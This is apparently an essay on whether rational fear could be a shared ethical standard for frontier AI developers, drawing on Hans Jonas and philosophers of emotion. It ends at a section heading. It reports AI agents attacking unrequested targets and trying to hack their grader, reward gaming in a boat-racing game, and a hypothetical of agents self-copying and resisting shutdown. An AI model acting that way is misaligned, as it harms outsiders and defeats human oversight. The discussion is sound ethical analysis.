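# Rational Fear as a Shared Ethical Standard for Developers of Powerful Technologies

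## The question and the terms it uses

Rational fear as a shared ethical standard is a proposal to bind people who build dangerous technologies to a common rule of conduct. Moral philosophers have not settled what a good future would look like, and engineers, companies and governments disagree about it. They may still agree that nobody should risk certain outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic or the permanent loss of human control over machines. The proposal would base the rule on that agreement without trying to resolve the disagreement about what is good.

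The idea has a philosophical source in Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that evils are easier to identify than goods. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) applies this argument to autonomous weapons. The idea also has a political version in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched at the United Nations in September 2025, whose lead organisers are Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a set of prohibitions, which the organisers describe as the "lowest common denominator" among rival states. In a statement reprinted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), Segerie argued that nations unable to agree on what they want to do with AI must at least agree on what it "must never do".

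The petition addresses governments, but more than 300 prominent people have signed it, and some of them work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer; and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. It is harder to know whether such people could hold one another to a limit than whether they would sign a statement. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI together, agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). If the leaders of one company can share this aversion and still disagree about what to do, rival companies will find it no easier to agree.

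### Fear, anxiety, risk and uncertainty

Fear is an unpleasant response to something a person takes to be dangerous, and it brings an urge to stop or get away. A walker who jumps back from a snake on the path is afraid. The fear is fitting if the snake really is dangerous, whether or not feeling it is useful. It is rational if the walker's evidence supports it and it is in proportion to the danger. A fear can be rational without being fitting. The grass snake, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), has no poison, but fear of it can be rational if the walker has good reason to think it is a viper.

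Anxiety has a less definite object than fear. In *Anxiety*, Kurth defines it as a response to uncertainty about a possible threat, made up of worried thoughts, unpleasant feelings of concern and a tendency toward caution. Someone who has heard that there are vipers somewhere in the meadow and wonders whether to turn back is anxious. Kurth thinks anxiety can be valuable because it prompts people to notice uncertainty and assess the risk. People do not keep the two terms distinct in ordinary speech, and much of what AI developers call fear would count as anxiety under this definition, since they cannot say exactly what form the harm would take.

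Risk awareness means knowing about a possible harm and attending to it, with or without feeling afraid. A biologist who crosses the same meadow in thick boots, watching the ground, is well aware of the risk and may be calm. The same is true of an engineer who runs every safety test on a new model. These cases raise the question of whether fear adds anything to calm awareness.

The word "risk" itself has several technical meanings. In one of them it is simply the probability of an unwanted event. In the meaning that is now standard in many disciplines, which entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, it is that probability multiplied by a measure of how severe the event would be:

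risk = probability × severity

Suppose one walk in ten thousand through the meadow ends in a bite, and one bite in a hundred kills. The risk of death is then one in a million per walk. Some analysts regard this as the only correct use of the word "risk", while several philosophers object that it omits things a risk assessment should cover. Both the chance of a bite and the chance that a bite kills matter to the proposal, because a fear can be out of proportion to either.

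In decision theory, uncertainty means having to choose without reliable probabilities. With a fair die, the odds are known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all real decisions involve some uncertainty, but the degree varies a great deal. Engineers can infer the failure rate of a well-documented component from long experience of its use, but for a new type of component they have only expert estimates, which they must keep revising. Someone walking through a meadow where nobody has ever counted the vipers also has to rely on estimates of the danger.

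Frontier AI is in that position too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He estimates the severity but gives no probability, saying only that this "could" happen. Someone who reads the incident report and tightens security shows risk awareness, while someone who lies awake over what the next swarm might do is anxious. Whether full-blown fear would be rational depends on how well the evidence from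 a minor incident supports a forecast about a major one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern the systems. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a developer's fear is unusual because the danger depends partly on what that developer and a few competitors decide to do next.

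Multiplying probability by severity also hides the distinction between a large risk and an unacceptable one, on which the proposal relies. Losing a thousand lives for certain and having a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion both come to a thousand expected deaths. Many people would still refuse to treat them alike, because the loss of a billion lives might be beyond repair. An unacceptable risk is one that may not be imposed whatever the ordinary benefits. The word "imposed" matters because the harms that frontier developers say they fear are what Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, calls societal risks. Such risks, like those of a liquefied gas plant, fall on people who mostly did not choose them, whereas people more or less choose individual risks, like those of a fatty diet.

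### A personal attitude, a norm and a law

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley, "I am also deeply afraid," in a speech published as Clark (2025), *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He was describing a personal attitude. Even if his fear is sincere and well founded, it does not bind anyone at a rival company.

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and criticise one another for breaking. A thousand engineers could each be privately afraid and still share no norm, because none would know what the others expected. Public declarations such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed, at least let colleagues see who shares the worry. A law differs from a norm because the state enforces it, even against people who never accepted it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts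 the use of AI-based video surveillance.

American politics in the autumn of 2026 shows how far apart a law and a shared ethical standard can be. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development on September 12, that Altman agreed within hours, and that the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. It also reports that by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei now holds that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Sacks is objecting to a law, so a person could fully accept his objection and still want developers to criticise, shun or refuse to work for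 a company that took reckless risks.

The proposal belongs in that middle ground. A norm among developers might later become law, and might make a law easier to pass and obey, but it would have to influence what developers do before then.

### Three tests for a shared standard

A norm must meet three conditions to be a shared standard: developers accept it in common, they can use it to decide what to do, and others can use it to judge their conduct.

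Acceptance comes from the people the standard is supposed to bind, including competitors with different values. It requires developers to agree both that an outcome would be terrible and that the rule covers their own work.

A standard gives guidance when a developer facing a concrete choice, such as whether to start a training run or release a finished model, can work out what the standard requires. "Do not cause a catastrophe" gives very little guidance. Two companies can sincerely accept it, and one may stop while the other speeds up because it believes a careful company should get there first.

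The remaining test is whether anyone can identify a breach, ideally someone outside the company and before the harm occurs. A rule against causing a catastrophe also does badly on this test, because the clearest evidence of a breach is the catastrophe itself.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues reached similar requirements in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They say a workable red line prohibits something that is well defined and measurable, obviously a severe harm, and wrong in every place and period. They checked nine candidate lines against these properties and found that several fell short. The line against helping a malicious person build a weapon of mass destruction is difficult to define, even though almost no one thinks an AI system should give such help, because what counts as effective help depends on the user's intent and existing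 knowledge. The line against discrimination falls short for a different reason. Most people condemn discrimination, but jurisdictions disagree about which groups the prohibition protects.

Vague wording makes a standard easier to agree on but tends to make it less useful as guidance. A recent example is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and Brockman dated November 30, 2026. It proposes "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and it would let companies pass successive levels of capability only after demonstrating "sufficient safeguards". Downes (2026), in a commentary on the memo, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh, since OpenAI offers the memo as a starting point and suggests a technical measure of progress to go with it. Still, until someone defines "evolving" and "sufficient", a company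 could satisfy both principles while doing almost anything. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of policy specialists, there was still an urgent need to build a shared understanding of which AI risks are unacceptable and to find a diplomatic route to measurable thresholds.

### From a fear to an accountable developer

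The proposal needs six steps, and each depends on the one before it.

1. A rational fear: developers fear some outcome on good evidence and in proportion to the danger. This fails if the fear has another origin, a possibility that Dong, Conway and colleagues raise when they separate legitimate fears of AI, which developers should address, from those that may result from psychological barriers.
2. A duty: the fear gives developers a forward-looking responsibility, that is, a duty to see that the harm does not happen. This fails if a person can be right to be afraid and yet owe nobody any particular action.
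3. A common norm: developers come to expect the same restraint of one another. This fails if they fear different things, or if a shared fear unites them against the wrong target, as in the "othering" of AI described in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).
4. A decision rule: someone turns the norm into instructions, for instance with a risk threshold, a stated level of probability or capability beyond which work must stop or safeguards must be added. This fails if the wording is loose enough for companies to "move the goalposts" with each new model, a danger that *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, sees in the often weak or vague limits that companies have set for themselves.
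5. Compliance: developers follow the rule when following it is expensive. This fails if restraint costs a company its place in the market while its rivals carry on.
6. Accountability: developers have to explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences. This fails if nobody has that power, or if so many people contributed to the harm that no one answers for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

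A critic needs to reject only one step of the argument, and critics who reject the proposal may have little else in common. A sceptic about AI danger denies that the fear is rational. Someone who accepts the fear may deny that it creates a duty, or may accept the duty but argue that market pressures will keep companies from complying. A defender has to support each step differently, with evidence about the danger to show that the fear is rational and evidence about companies to show that they will comply.

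Amodei's views show that fearing a technology leaves open much of what its developers ought to do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei separates sober analysis of AI risk from "doomerism", a quasi-religious way of thinking whose adherents called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By November he considered the danger serious enough to justify slowing down. He also considered a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe development is possible. Other people might share all his fears and conclude that development should halt.

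### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The people who build frontier AI now say publicly that they fear it, and they continue to build it. In 2025 Clark gave two reasons for his fear. One was that AI systems pursue goals that do not quite match what people want from them. His example was a program OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, it circled through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. The other reason was that he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors. A year later Amodei wrote that this had begun across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026.

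*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

People can fear a technology and still build it without hypocrisy if others would build it anyway and a careful company makes the whole field safer. Amodei believes roughly this about Anthropic. The fears have also had some effect. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. But these measures are voluntary, and the executives who chose them can withdraw them. Umoh (2026) argued in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that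 executives who keep issuing warnings must eventually change how their companies act. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders cannot observe what a company believes, so they could not tell whether it had kept that promise.

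## When a fear is rational

Whether a developer's fear of an AI system is rational depends partly on what fear is about. Philosophers of emotion usually say that fear is about danger, so someone who is afraid of a snake takes it to be dangerous. They call danger the formal object of fear, which is the property a thing must have for fear of it to be fitting, just as loss is the formal object of grief. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, defines danger as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm to something valued. If the probability is zero, there is nothing to fear, and if a future harm is certain, Blatter thinks dread or despair fits better than fear.

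### Fitting, rational and useful

A fear can be fitting, rational or useful without being either of the other two. Suppose a laboratory technician is terrified of vial number 13 because she is superstitious about the number. She doesn't know that a colleague has mislabelled the vial and that it contains a lethal virus. Her fear is fitting because the vial is dangerous, but it is not rational, since she has no evidence of the danger, or useful, since it makes her hands shake and a spill more likely. Another technician fears a vial whose label names the virus but which contains only salt water. His fear is rational (philosophers often say "warranted"), but it is not fitting, since there is no danger, or useful, since it only makes him sleep badly. A trainee is afraid of a practice vial that she knows is harmless. Her fear is neither fitting nor rational, but it is useful if it helps her form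 careful habits that protect her later.

Usefulness is easy to confuse with the other two. Fritz's *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* describes a billionaire who offers a thousand dollars to anyone who feels no amusement at a very funny joke. The money is a reason not to be amused, but it doesn't make the joke less funny. Similarly, a company that promotes its calmest engineers gives them a reason not to be afraid, but doesn't make its systems safer.

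Danger involves a probability, but it is unclear which one matters. In Blatter's example, a broker calls an investor to say that the stock market has crashed, and the investor's phone dies before the broker can say more. The investor panics. But the money is already either gone or safe, so there is no longer an objective chance of losing it, and the investor knows this. If danger means an objective chance, the panic is unwarranted, which seems wrong. If it means whatever probability the investor believes, almost every sincere fear is fitting. Blatter also considers the probability that the investor's evidence supports, but objects that fitting and warranted fear would then be the same. Blatter proposes to stop defining a warranted fear as one that a person has good reason to think fitting.

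Developers are often in the investor's position. A trained model either tends to deceive its testers in certain circumstances or does not, and the developer does not know which. A standard of conduct should use the probability that the evidence supports, because colleagues and outsiders can examine evidence, while nobody can look up the objective chance in advance. Two companies with different evidence can then rationally fear the same kind of system to different degrees, and they would have to share their test results to fear it equally.

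### Dangers that someone has under control

*Fear beyond danger* (de Vignemont, 2024) analyses cold-blooded reactions to danger and concludes that the formal object of fear is the unsafe, not the dangerous. Whether something is unsafe depends both on whether it can do harm and on whether someone has it under control. A snake handler who feels calm looking at a viper through glass is therefore reacting fittingly as long as the glass holds, even though the viper is dangerous. On the usual account, which ties fear to danger, her calm would need explaining.

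The disagreement matters for engineers because much of their work is bringing dangerous things under control. An engineer might build the containment for a model that can write working cyberattacks, and then feel calm about the model. If fear responds to danger, a critic can fault her calm by pointing to what the model can do. But if fear responds to what is unsafe, her calm is fitting if and only if the containment works, so the critic has to show that it doesn't. De Vignemont's account is more helpful here because it directs attention to whether the containment works, which people can test.

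Calm among the people who built a system is poor evidence that it is safe. People are less afraid when they feel more able to handle a situation, and an engineer who trusts her safeguards will feel able to handle it whether or not the safeguards work.

Control also varies from person to person. Members of the public who depend on the containment cannot inspect or operate it. They can rationally be more afraid than the engineer even if everyone agrees about what the model could do, so agreement about the danger is not enough to produce a shared fear.

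### More anxiety than anyone could feel

Much of what developers feel is closer to anxiety than to fear, and Fritz argues that almost everyone has grounds for far more anxiety than is good for them. On Fritz's account, anxiety about an outcome is fitting whenever the outcome is bad and the person's evidence leaves open whether it will happen. Because this standard depends on the person's evidence rather than the facts, "fitting" here comes close to "rational".

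Fritz imagines a lottery with 999 blank slips and one bearing a person's name. If the name is drawn, the person must give away their most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Anxiety is fitting even though the probability is one in a thousand, and Fritz thinks some anxiety would still be fitting at one in a hundred thousand. But then anxiety is also a fitting response to cancer, war, unemployment and an enormous number of other misfortunes that nobody can rule out.

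Fritz adds that fittingness requires anxiety rather than just permitting it. Suppose someone learns of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feels only as anxious as they would if a niece were about to stub her toe. That reaction is too weak, and feeling nothing can hardly be better. Prudence, which concerns a person's own well-being, counts against anxiety because anxiety is unpleasant and often useless. For example, anxiety is fitting when a relative's operation is over and the result is five minutes away, but it cannot help anyone.

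Fritz considers four ways of reducing the demand. The first is that anxiety is called for only when a person is attending to the bad outcome, but an evening news bulletin draws attention to many bad outcomes. The second is that the outcome must exceed some threshold of probability and severity. Fritz responds with the example of an onlooker, trapped behind a transparent barrier, who watches a child play with a toy that has a 5 percent chance of blinding the child in one eye. Complete calm seems wrong there, so the threshold must be low, and much of the news will exceed it. The third is that anxiety becomes less fitting with time, as grief may, but someone who has to wait until midnight to hear about an operation can fittingly be more anxious at midnight than at noon. The fourth is that anxiety is fitting only where it can help a person decide what to do. Fritz replies that this mistakes usefulness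 for fittingness, since the onlooker's anxiety is fitting even though it is useless.

If Fritz is right, fear of AI qualifies as fitting too easily, because even a tiny chance of catastrophe is enough. The same is true of countless other disasters, so developers who tried to act on every fitting fear would have to address all of them. Defenders of the proposal therefore need a way to choose among fitting fears. A standard could set a threshold and concentrate on harms that developers are able to prevent, even though both ideas fail as accounts of fittingness. Fritz accepts that anxiety can be prudent when a person is well placed to make a difference, and a developer who can postpone a release is in that position.

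The conflict with prudence is less of a threat to a moral standard. An engineer's worry may be bad for her and good for everybody else, and people are often morally required to bear burdens of that sort. A moral standard could not reasonably require constant anxiety, though, and perhaps it need not require any. Fritz imagines someone injecting the waiting relative with a drug that removes all anxiety for a while. The relative still cares just as much about the patient. A standard could likewise require developers to care about a danger and take precautions without requiring them to feel anxious.

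### Fear as evidence

A rational fear is based on the evidence. A further question is whether fear can itself be evidence, for example whether an engineer's unease about a system is a reason to think something is wrong with it.

Many psychologists have been wary of this idea. Roeser recounts in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that Paul Slovic and other researchers found that feelings such as dread strongly influence how laypeople judge risks, a mental shortcut known as the affect heuristic. The dominant explanation divides thinking into two systems, one quick, emotional and unreliable, the other slow, analytical and more trustworthy. Slovic thinks that analysis should correct feeling, but also that feelings show what people value. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more suspicious of emotion. He argues that it leads to probability neglect, in which people think about how bad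 an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is, so that a one-in-a-million chance of a plane crash frightens them as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance. He proposes cost-benefit analysis as the remedy.

De Vignemont's work on perception gives another reason for caution. In *The Perceptual World of Danger* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she proposes that seeing a threat puts vision into an "alert mode", which serves to keep the person alive rather than to give an accurate picture for its own sake. People can take their time looking for mushrooms but have to spot a snake at once. A process that favors speed will probably produce some false alarms, which is acceptable when the threat may be a snake. An engineer deciding whether to release a model usually has days or weeks, so they have less excuse for relying on a first reaction.

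Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, rejects the two-system picture and draws a different lesson from Slovic's research. Laypeople's estimates of how many deaths various technologies cause each year came close to those of experts, but the two groups differed significantly on how *risky* the technologies were. Experts mostly judged risk by annual deaths, while laypeople also considered factors such as whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, how fairly it was distributed, and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Slovic's group eventually listed 18 such factors. Moral philosophers regard many of them as legitimate, and Roeser concludes that emotions help people notice them. On this view, a person's alarm about a nearby chemical plant may be partly a perception that its owners are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

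Roeser also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who lost their emotions after damage to a particular part of the brain. They scored as well as before on intelligence tests, but they took risks that other people found unacceptable and could no longer make moral judgements in concrete situations. This is evidence that people need emotions to decide well, but not that any particular fear is accurate. Roeser treats fear as ambiguous, less clearly concerned with moral matters than sympathy or indignation and more likely to rest on a phobia or a factual mistake. Fear of flying, for instance, often persists despite good evidence that planes are safe. But scientists were more worried about nanotechnology than the public was, and Roeser infers that their fear came from understanding the technology. The inference is plausible, and AI developers could make the same argument for their own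 fears, but experts can still share a mistake.

Roeser (2010), in *Emotional Engineers*, concludes that engineers should cultivate their moral emotions instead of trying to be unemotional calculators, because they influence the risks of a technology more directly than anyone else. A review of the teaching literature, *Emotions in Engineering Ethics Education*, classes this as a view that emotions add to moral reasoning without replacing it. Roeser recognises that emotions can also mislead engineers, who may be in love with their own technology or anxious about funding and prestige. She advises them to try to see the technology from the point of view of its potential victims.

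The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm doubts that emotions can contribute so much to decisions about risk. Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, quotes her objections and answers them. Hayenhjelm finds it plausible that emotions inform people about a situation in front of them, but argues that decisions about risk seldom concern such situations. In an abstract case, people can respond only to a description, and its writer has already influenced what stands out. She also asks how anyone could tell correct emotions from incorrect ones without an objective standard of right and wrong.

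Roeser replies that there are objective moral truths, but that people have only fallible ways of finding them. Moral knowledge requires factual knowledge, logical reasoning and emotion, and any of these can go wrong. People therefore have to examine their emotions, partly by discussing them with others who see the matter differently. She adds that agreement can be more of a problem than disagreement, because it can keep people from seeing that they might be mistaken.

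Hayenhjelm's point about descriptions is a particular problem for fears about AI. Nobody has witnessed a permanent loss of human control over machines, so anyone who fears it is responding to a scenario that somebody wrote. Roeser's reply does not solve this problem, but it gives fear a more modest role. Although fear cannot show how probable the loss is, it can prompt people to ask questions about consent and fairness that a calculation may leave out. Her warning about agreement also counts against treating a shared fear as proof that it is justified. If a thousand developers have read the same scenarios, their shared alarm may be little more evidence than one developer's.

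### Fear of AI as hostility to outsiders

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI comes from something other than danger. In his 2023 Quillette essay, he compares it to the old human habit of uniting against whoever seems different. He thinks part of the fear is prejudice against the idea of a metal mind, and part is a fear of change that grows where knowledge is lacking. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs his argument as follows. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to pursue values that would make the future worthless. On this reconstruction, those expectations are false, so the extra fear is a kind of arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

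Nearly everything depends on whether the expectations are false, and Hanson relies on economics to answer that. He argues that companies monitor and test their AIs because they are liable for the damage their AIs cause, and because they and their customers bear most of the losses from mistakes. Many suppliers compete, and change is usually gradual even when it is fast. Economists think people seldom try to seize one another's property by force mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, so an AI would not need human kindness to behave. Hanson expects the worst failures to resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners. For failures that might hurt outsiders more than the company, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

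One way to test the charge of prejudice is to replace the AI with people. If a company hired ten thousand contractors who worked faster than any supervisor could follow, and some of them had already broken into other firms' computers without being asked, most people would be alarmed, and nobody would attribute their alarm to prejudice against contractors. A fear of AI that would apply equally to people does not depend on AI being alien. Other fears do less well on this test. Hanson describes critics who would object to AIs running civilisation even if the AIs had earned that position fairly, under the rules that now decide which humans run things. If those critics would accept the same success from human strangers, they need a further reason to object to it in AIs.

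Hanson's economic claims have held up unevenly. In 2023 he wrote that AIs were not yet powerful enough to cause harm, but the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face has since made that claim out of date. The incident did little damage, as Hanson might have predicted, but the attacks reached outsiders, and his argument is weakest where failures harm outsiders. Deterrence is also less certain than he suggests. It works on those who expect to be caught and have something to lose, and AI agents may not meet either condition. Hanson grants that AIs may act strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it, but he answers that humans do the same, which is why organisations test and monitor them.

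Even if Hanson is right about where the fear comes from, it could still be rational. A man who dislikes all dogs has good reason to fear one that is staggering and foaming at the mouth. But if people would feel uneasy about an unfamiliar kind of mind whether or not it was dangerous, their unease is not evidence of danger, and the case for fear has to rest on tests and incidents.

### A worked example: losing control of AI agents

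Suppose a company is about to release ten thousand copies of a coding agent with internet access, and the engineer in charge is afraid of losing control of them. She can examine this fear by asking what exactly she is afraid of, what evidence supports the fear, whether it is proportionate to the danger, and how much control she has over the outcome.

"Losing control" is too vague to examine, so she begins by saying what would happen and to whom. She fears that agents will copy themselves onto other people's computers and that her staff will be unable to stop them. This would harm something people value, and it is possible but not certain, so fear can be a fitting response. If she could not name such an event, the sensible response would be to investigate.

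The attacks in the OpenAI incident are some evidence, but they involved another company's agents, so she needs results from her own. Suppose that in 2,000 realistic trials the agent broke into an outside computer four times and never copied itself. That is a break-in rate of 0.2 percent, so if each of the ten thousand copies performs one similar task, she should expect about 20 break-ins. Her evidence for self-copying is weaker, but its absence from the trials does not rule it out. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/2,000, or 15 cases among ten thousand copies. The calculation also assumes that agents behave in tests as they would after release, which may be too optimistic.

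To judge proportion, she has to consider how much damage a copying agent could do and how likely that damage is. Take $200 billion as the cost of a takeover of much of the internet, in line with Amodei's "hundreds of billions". If the chance that this release causes one is 1 in 10,000, then

expected loss = 1/10,000 × $200 billion = $20 million

A delay that cost $5 million and removed most of that risk would be worth paying for. If the probability were one in a million, the expected loss would be $200,000, and on this calculation the delay would not be worth it. She cannot use survey estimates of AI risk to determine which probability is right, because they concern AI in general and not her agent. But she can check herself for probability neglect by asking whether she would be just as frightened if the probability were one in a million. She can also consider what the calculation omits, such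 as the fact that the owners of those computers never agreed to the risk.

Her confidence in the company's shutdown system is not evidence that she has control, especially if she designed it. A better test is for colleagues who had no part in building it to try to stop the agents on an isolated network, including agents instructed to resist. How dangerous these agents are depends partly on whether staff can reliably stop them, whereas a lethal virus is just as lethal in a locked freezer. If the shutdown fails in one drill out of five, she has good reason to fear this release. If it works every time under realistic conditions, she has reason to watch the agents closely but much less reason to fear them. People outside the company could rationally remain more afraid than she is until they had seen the results.

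## Hans Jonas's case for a duty to fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, Hans Jonas argued that people who feel no fear in the face of a real danger have a duty to develop it. He worried more about them than about someone like an engineer who is already afraid and so can ask whether her fear is rational.

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger. He left Germany after the Nazis took power and fought against them in the British army. When he returned to his home town as a soldier, he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. He later taught in New York. *The Imperative of Responsibility* made him famous in West Germany, and he recalled in his memoirs that members of every party invoked him in parliament (quoted in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and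 Aristotle*, Ferguson 2025). According to *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen 2014), scholars generally credit him with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before a harm is proven. Jonas never used the term himself.

### The argument in seven steps

Jonas (1972) had already set out the opening of the argument in *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to scholars of religion. The full argument is as follows.

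1. Technology has given human action a new reach. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, a chorus marvels at ships and ploughs, but the sea and the earth recover from everything people do to them. Modern technology can damage the whole biosphere, its effects accumulate, and people can now do far more than they can predict. This step is factual.
2. Older ethics does not cover such actions. "Love thy neighbor" concerns people who are alive at the same time. Immanuel Kant's test asks whether everyone could consistently act on the same principle, and Jonas saw no inconsistency in a humanity that enjoys itself and then dies out. This step combines a factual claim about earlier philosophers with a moral judgement that they left something out.
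3. People recognise evils more easily than goods. They also disagree about them less, and often discover what they value by recoiling from its loss. Jonas called this method of discovery the heuristics of fear. For example, a reader who is repelled by the drugged, contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* learns that she values something besides contentment. This is a factual claim about psychology.
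4. People who hold such power must imagine its distant effects, with the best help that science can give. This is a moral claim.
5. They must also summon a feeling that fits what they have imagined. This is a moral claim too, but it relies on a psychological one, that people seldom act on a duty they do not feel.
6. When so much is at stake and prediction is so poor, the bad prognosis takes priority over the good one. This is a moral rule for acting in ignorance.
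7. Nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. By "essence" Jonas meant what makes a life genuinely human, above all freedom and the capacity for responsibility. This step rests on his metaphysics.

Jonas used the ban on gambling with humanity to justify the priority of the bad prognosis. Fear helps people discover what they could lose and moves them to protect it, but Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) stresses in *The Heuristics of Fear* that it is not the foundation of the argument. On Jonas's view, people would have the duty even if nobody were afraid.

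Jonas based his case on a theory of life in which even the simplest organism acts for an end, if only to keep itself alive. He held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and infinitely better than its absence. Only human beings, as far as he knew, can take responsibility for other living things. If humans disappeared, responsibility would too, so he concluded that their first responsibility is to make sure that responsible beings continue to exist. He thought this held even if unhappiness continued to outweigh happiness, which sets him apart from anyone who wants humanity to survive because most lives are good.

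### Fear on behalf of other people

Thomas Hobbes based his political philosophy on the fear of violent death, which people feel whether they want to or not. Jonas thought this fear could mostly be trusted to prevent nuclear war, because everyone can picture dying in one. He worried more about a slow catastrophe in which growing production, consumption and population exhaust the planet. Most of its victims are not yet born. Nobody alive today loves them or will share their fate, so a forecast of their suffering stirs little feeling.

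In the 1972 lecture, Jonas treated this as a serious limit on fear. He thought fear could deal with dangers close enough to strike the people who cause them, but that distant dangers called for something like awe of the sacred. He admitted that ethics could no longer draw on religion for help. The book repeats this diagnosis but argues that people can overcome the limit by educating their feelings until the mere thought of a future calamity moves them. Jonas called the result a "spiritual" fear, because it comes from deliberate effort and not from a threat to oneself.

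AI developers are only partly in the position he described. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could do enormous damage within a year, developers would be among the victims, and ordinary fear might be enough. It would help less against a loss of control that took decades. Fear for oneself can be too weak even when the danger is close. An engineer might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in exchange for a cure for her own illness. That may be a reasonable choice for herself, but it gives her no right to impose the same risk on everyone else.

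### What kind of "ought" this is

Someone who says that people ought to be afraid may mean that fear would be fitting or useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson finds all three claims in Jonas, along with a separate demand that people make themselves afraid. Greta Thunberg made a similar demand when she told the World Economic Forum in 2019, "I want you to panic." Ferguson calls such demands "strong".

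Ferguson uses Aristotle to defend a duty to fear against the objection that nobody can feel fear on command, and people cannot have a duty to do what they cannot do. Aristotle defined fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future evil. People do not control everything they imagine, as dreams show, but they can choose to picture a bad outcome or refuse to think about it. Aristotle also held that fear makes a distant danger seem close and inclines people to deliberate, and he advised lawgivers to make faraway dangers seem near so that citizens would stay on guard. Ferguson reads Jonas as asking citizens to make such dangers seem near for themselves.

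The duty is therefore to use one's imagination, whether or not doing so makes one's heart race. A driver who once nearly crashed at an intersection can remember it when she approaches that intersection again, and slow down.

This adds to fittingness, which does not oblige anyone to look for dangers. A team that has never considered how its model might help someone make a weapon has no fear to assess. Under Ferguson's version of the duty, its members would have to work out in detail how a release could go wrong and who would suffer. Colleagues could check whether they had done this work, whereas they could not check whether someone had met a duty to feel fear. The duty also avoids the difficulty Fritz found with fitting anxiety, since it does not require people to be anxious about every misfortune they cannot rule out.

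Ferguson also thinks that people who say "we are afraid, and you should be too" are pressing others to feel as the group does. On Ferguson's account, this pressure gives a person some reason to re-examine their own reaction, which may show that the group is wrong. In practice, the pressure may simply produce conformity, and a company could use the same pressure to keep its engineers calm. Roeser's warning that agreement can hide a mistake applies to both cases.

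Ferguson has doubts about Jonas's own position. Some people respond to a good argument without being afraid, and Ferguson suspects that Jonas's insistence on feeling is an empirical claim "from the armchair". Fear can also lead to despair, fatigue or stubborn denial, and Jonas gave little advice on how to prevent this. These objections apply much more to the duty to feel than to the duty to imagine.

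### Whether the worst forecast should win

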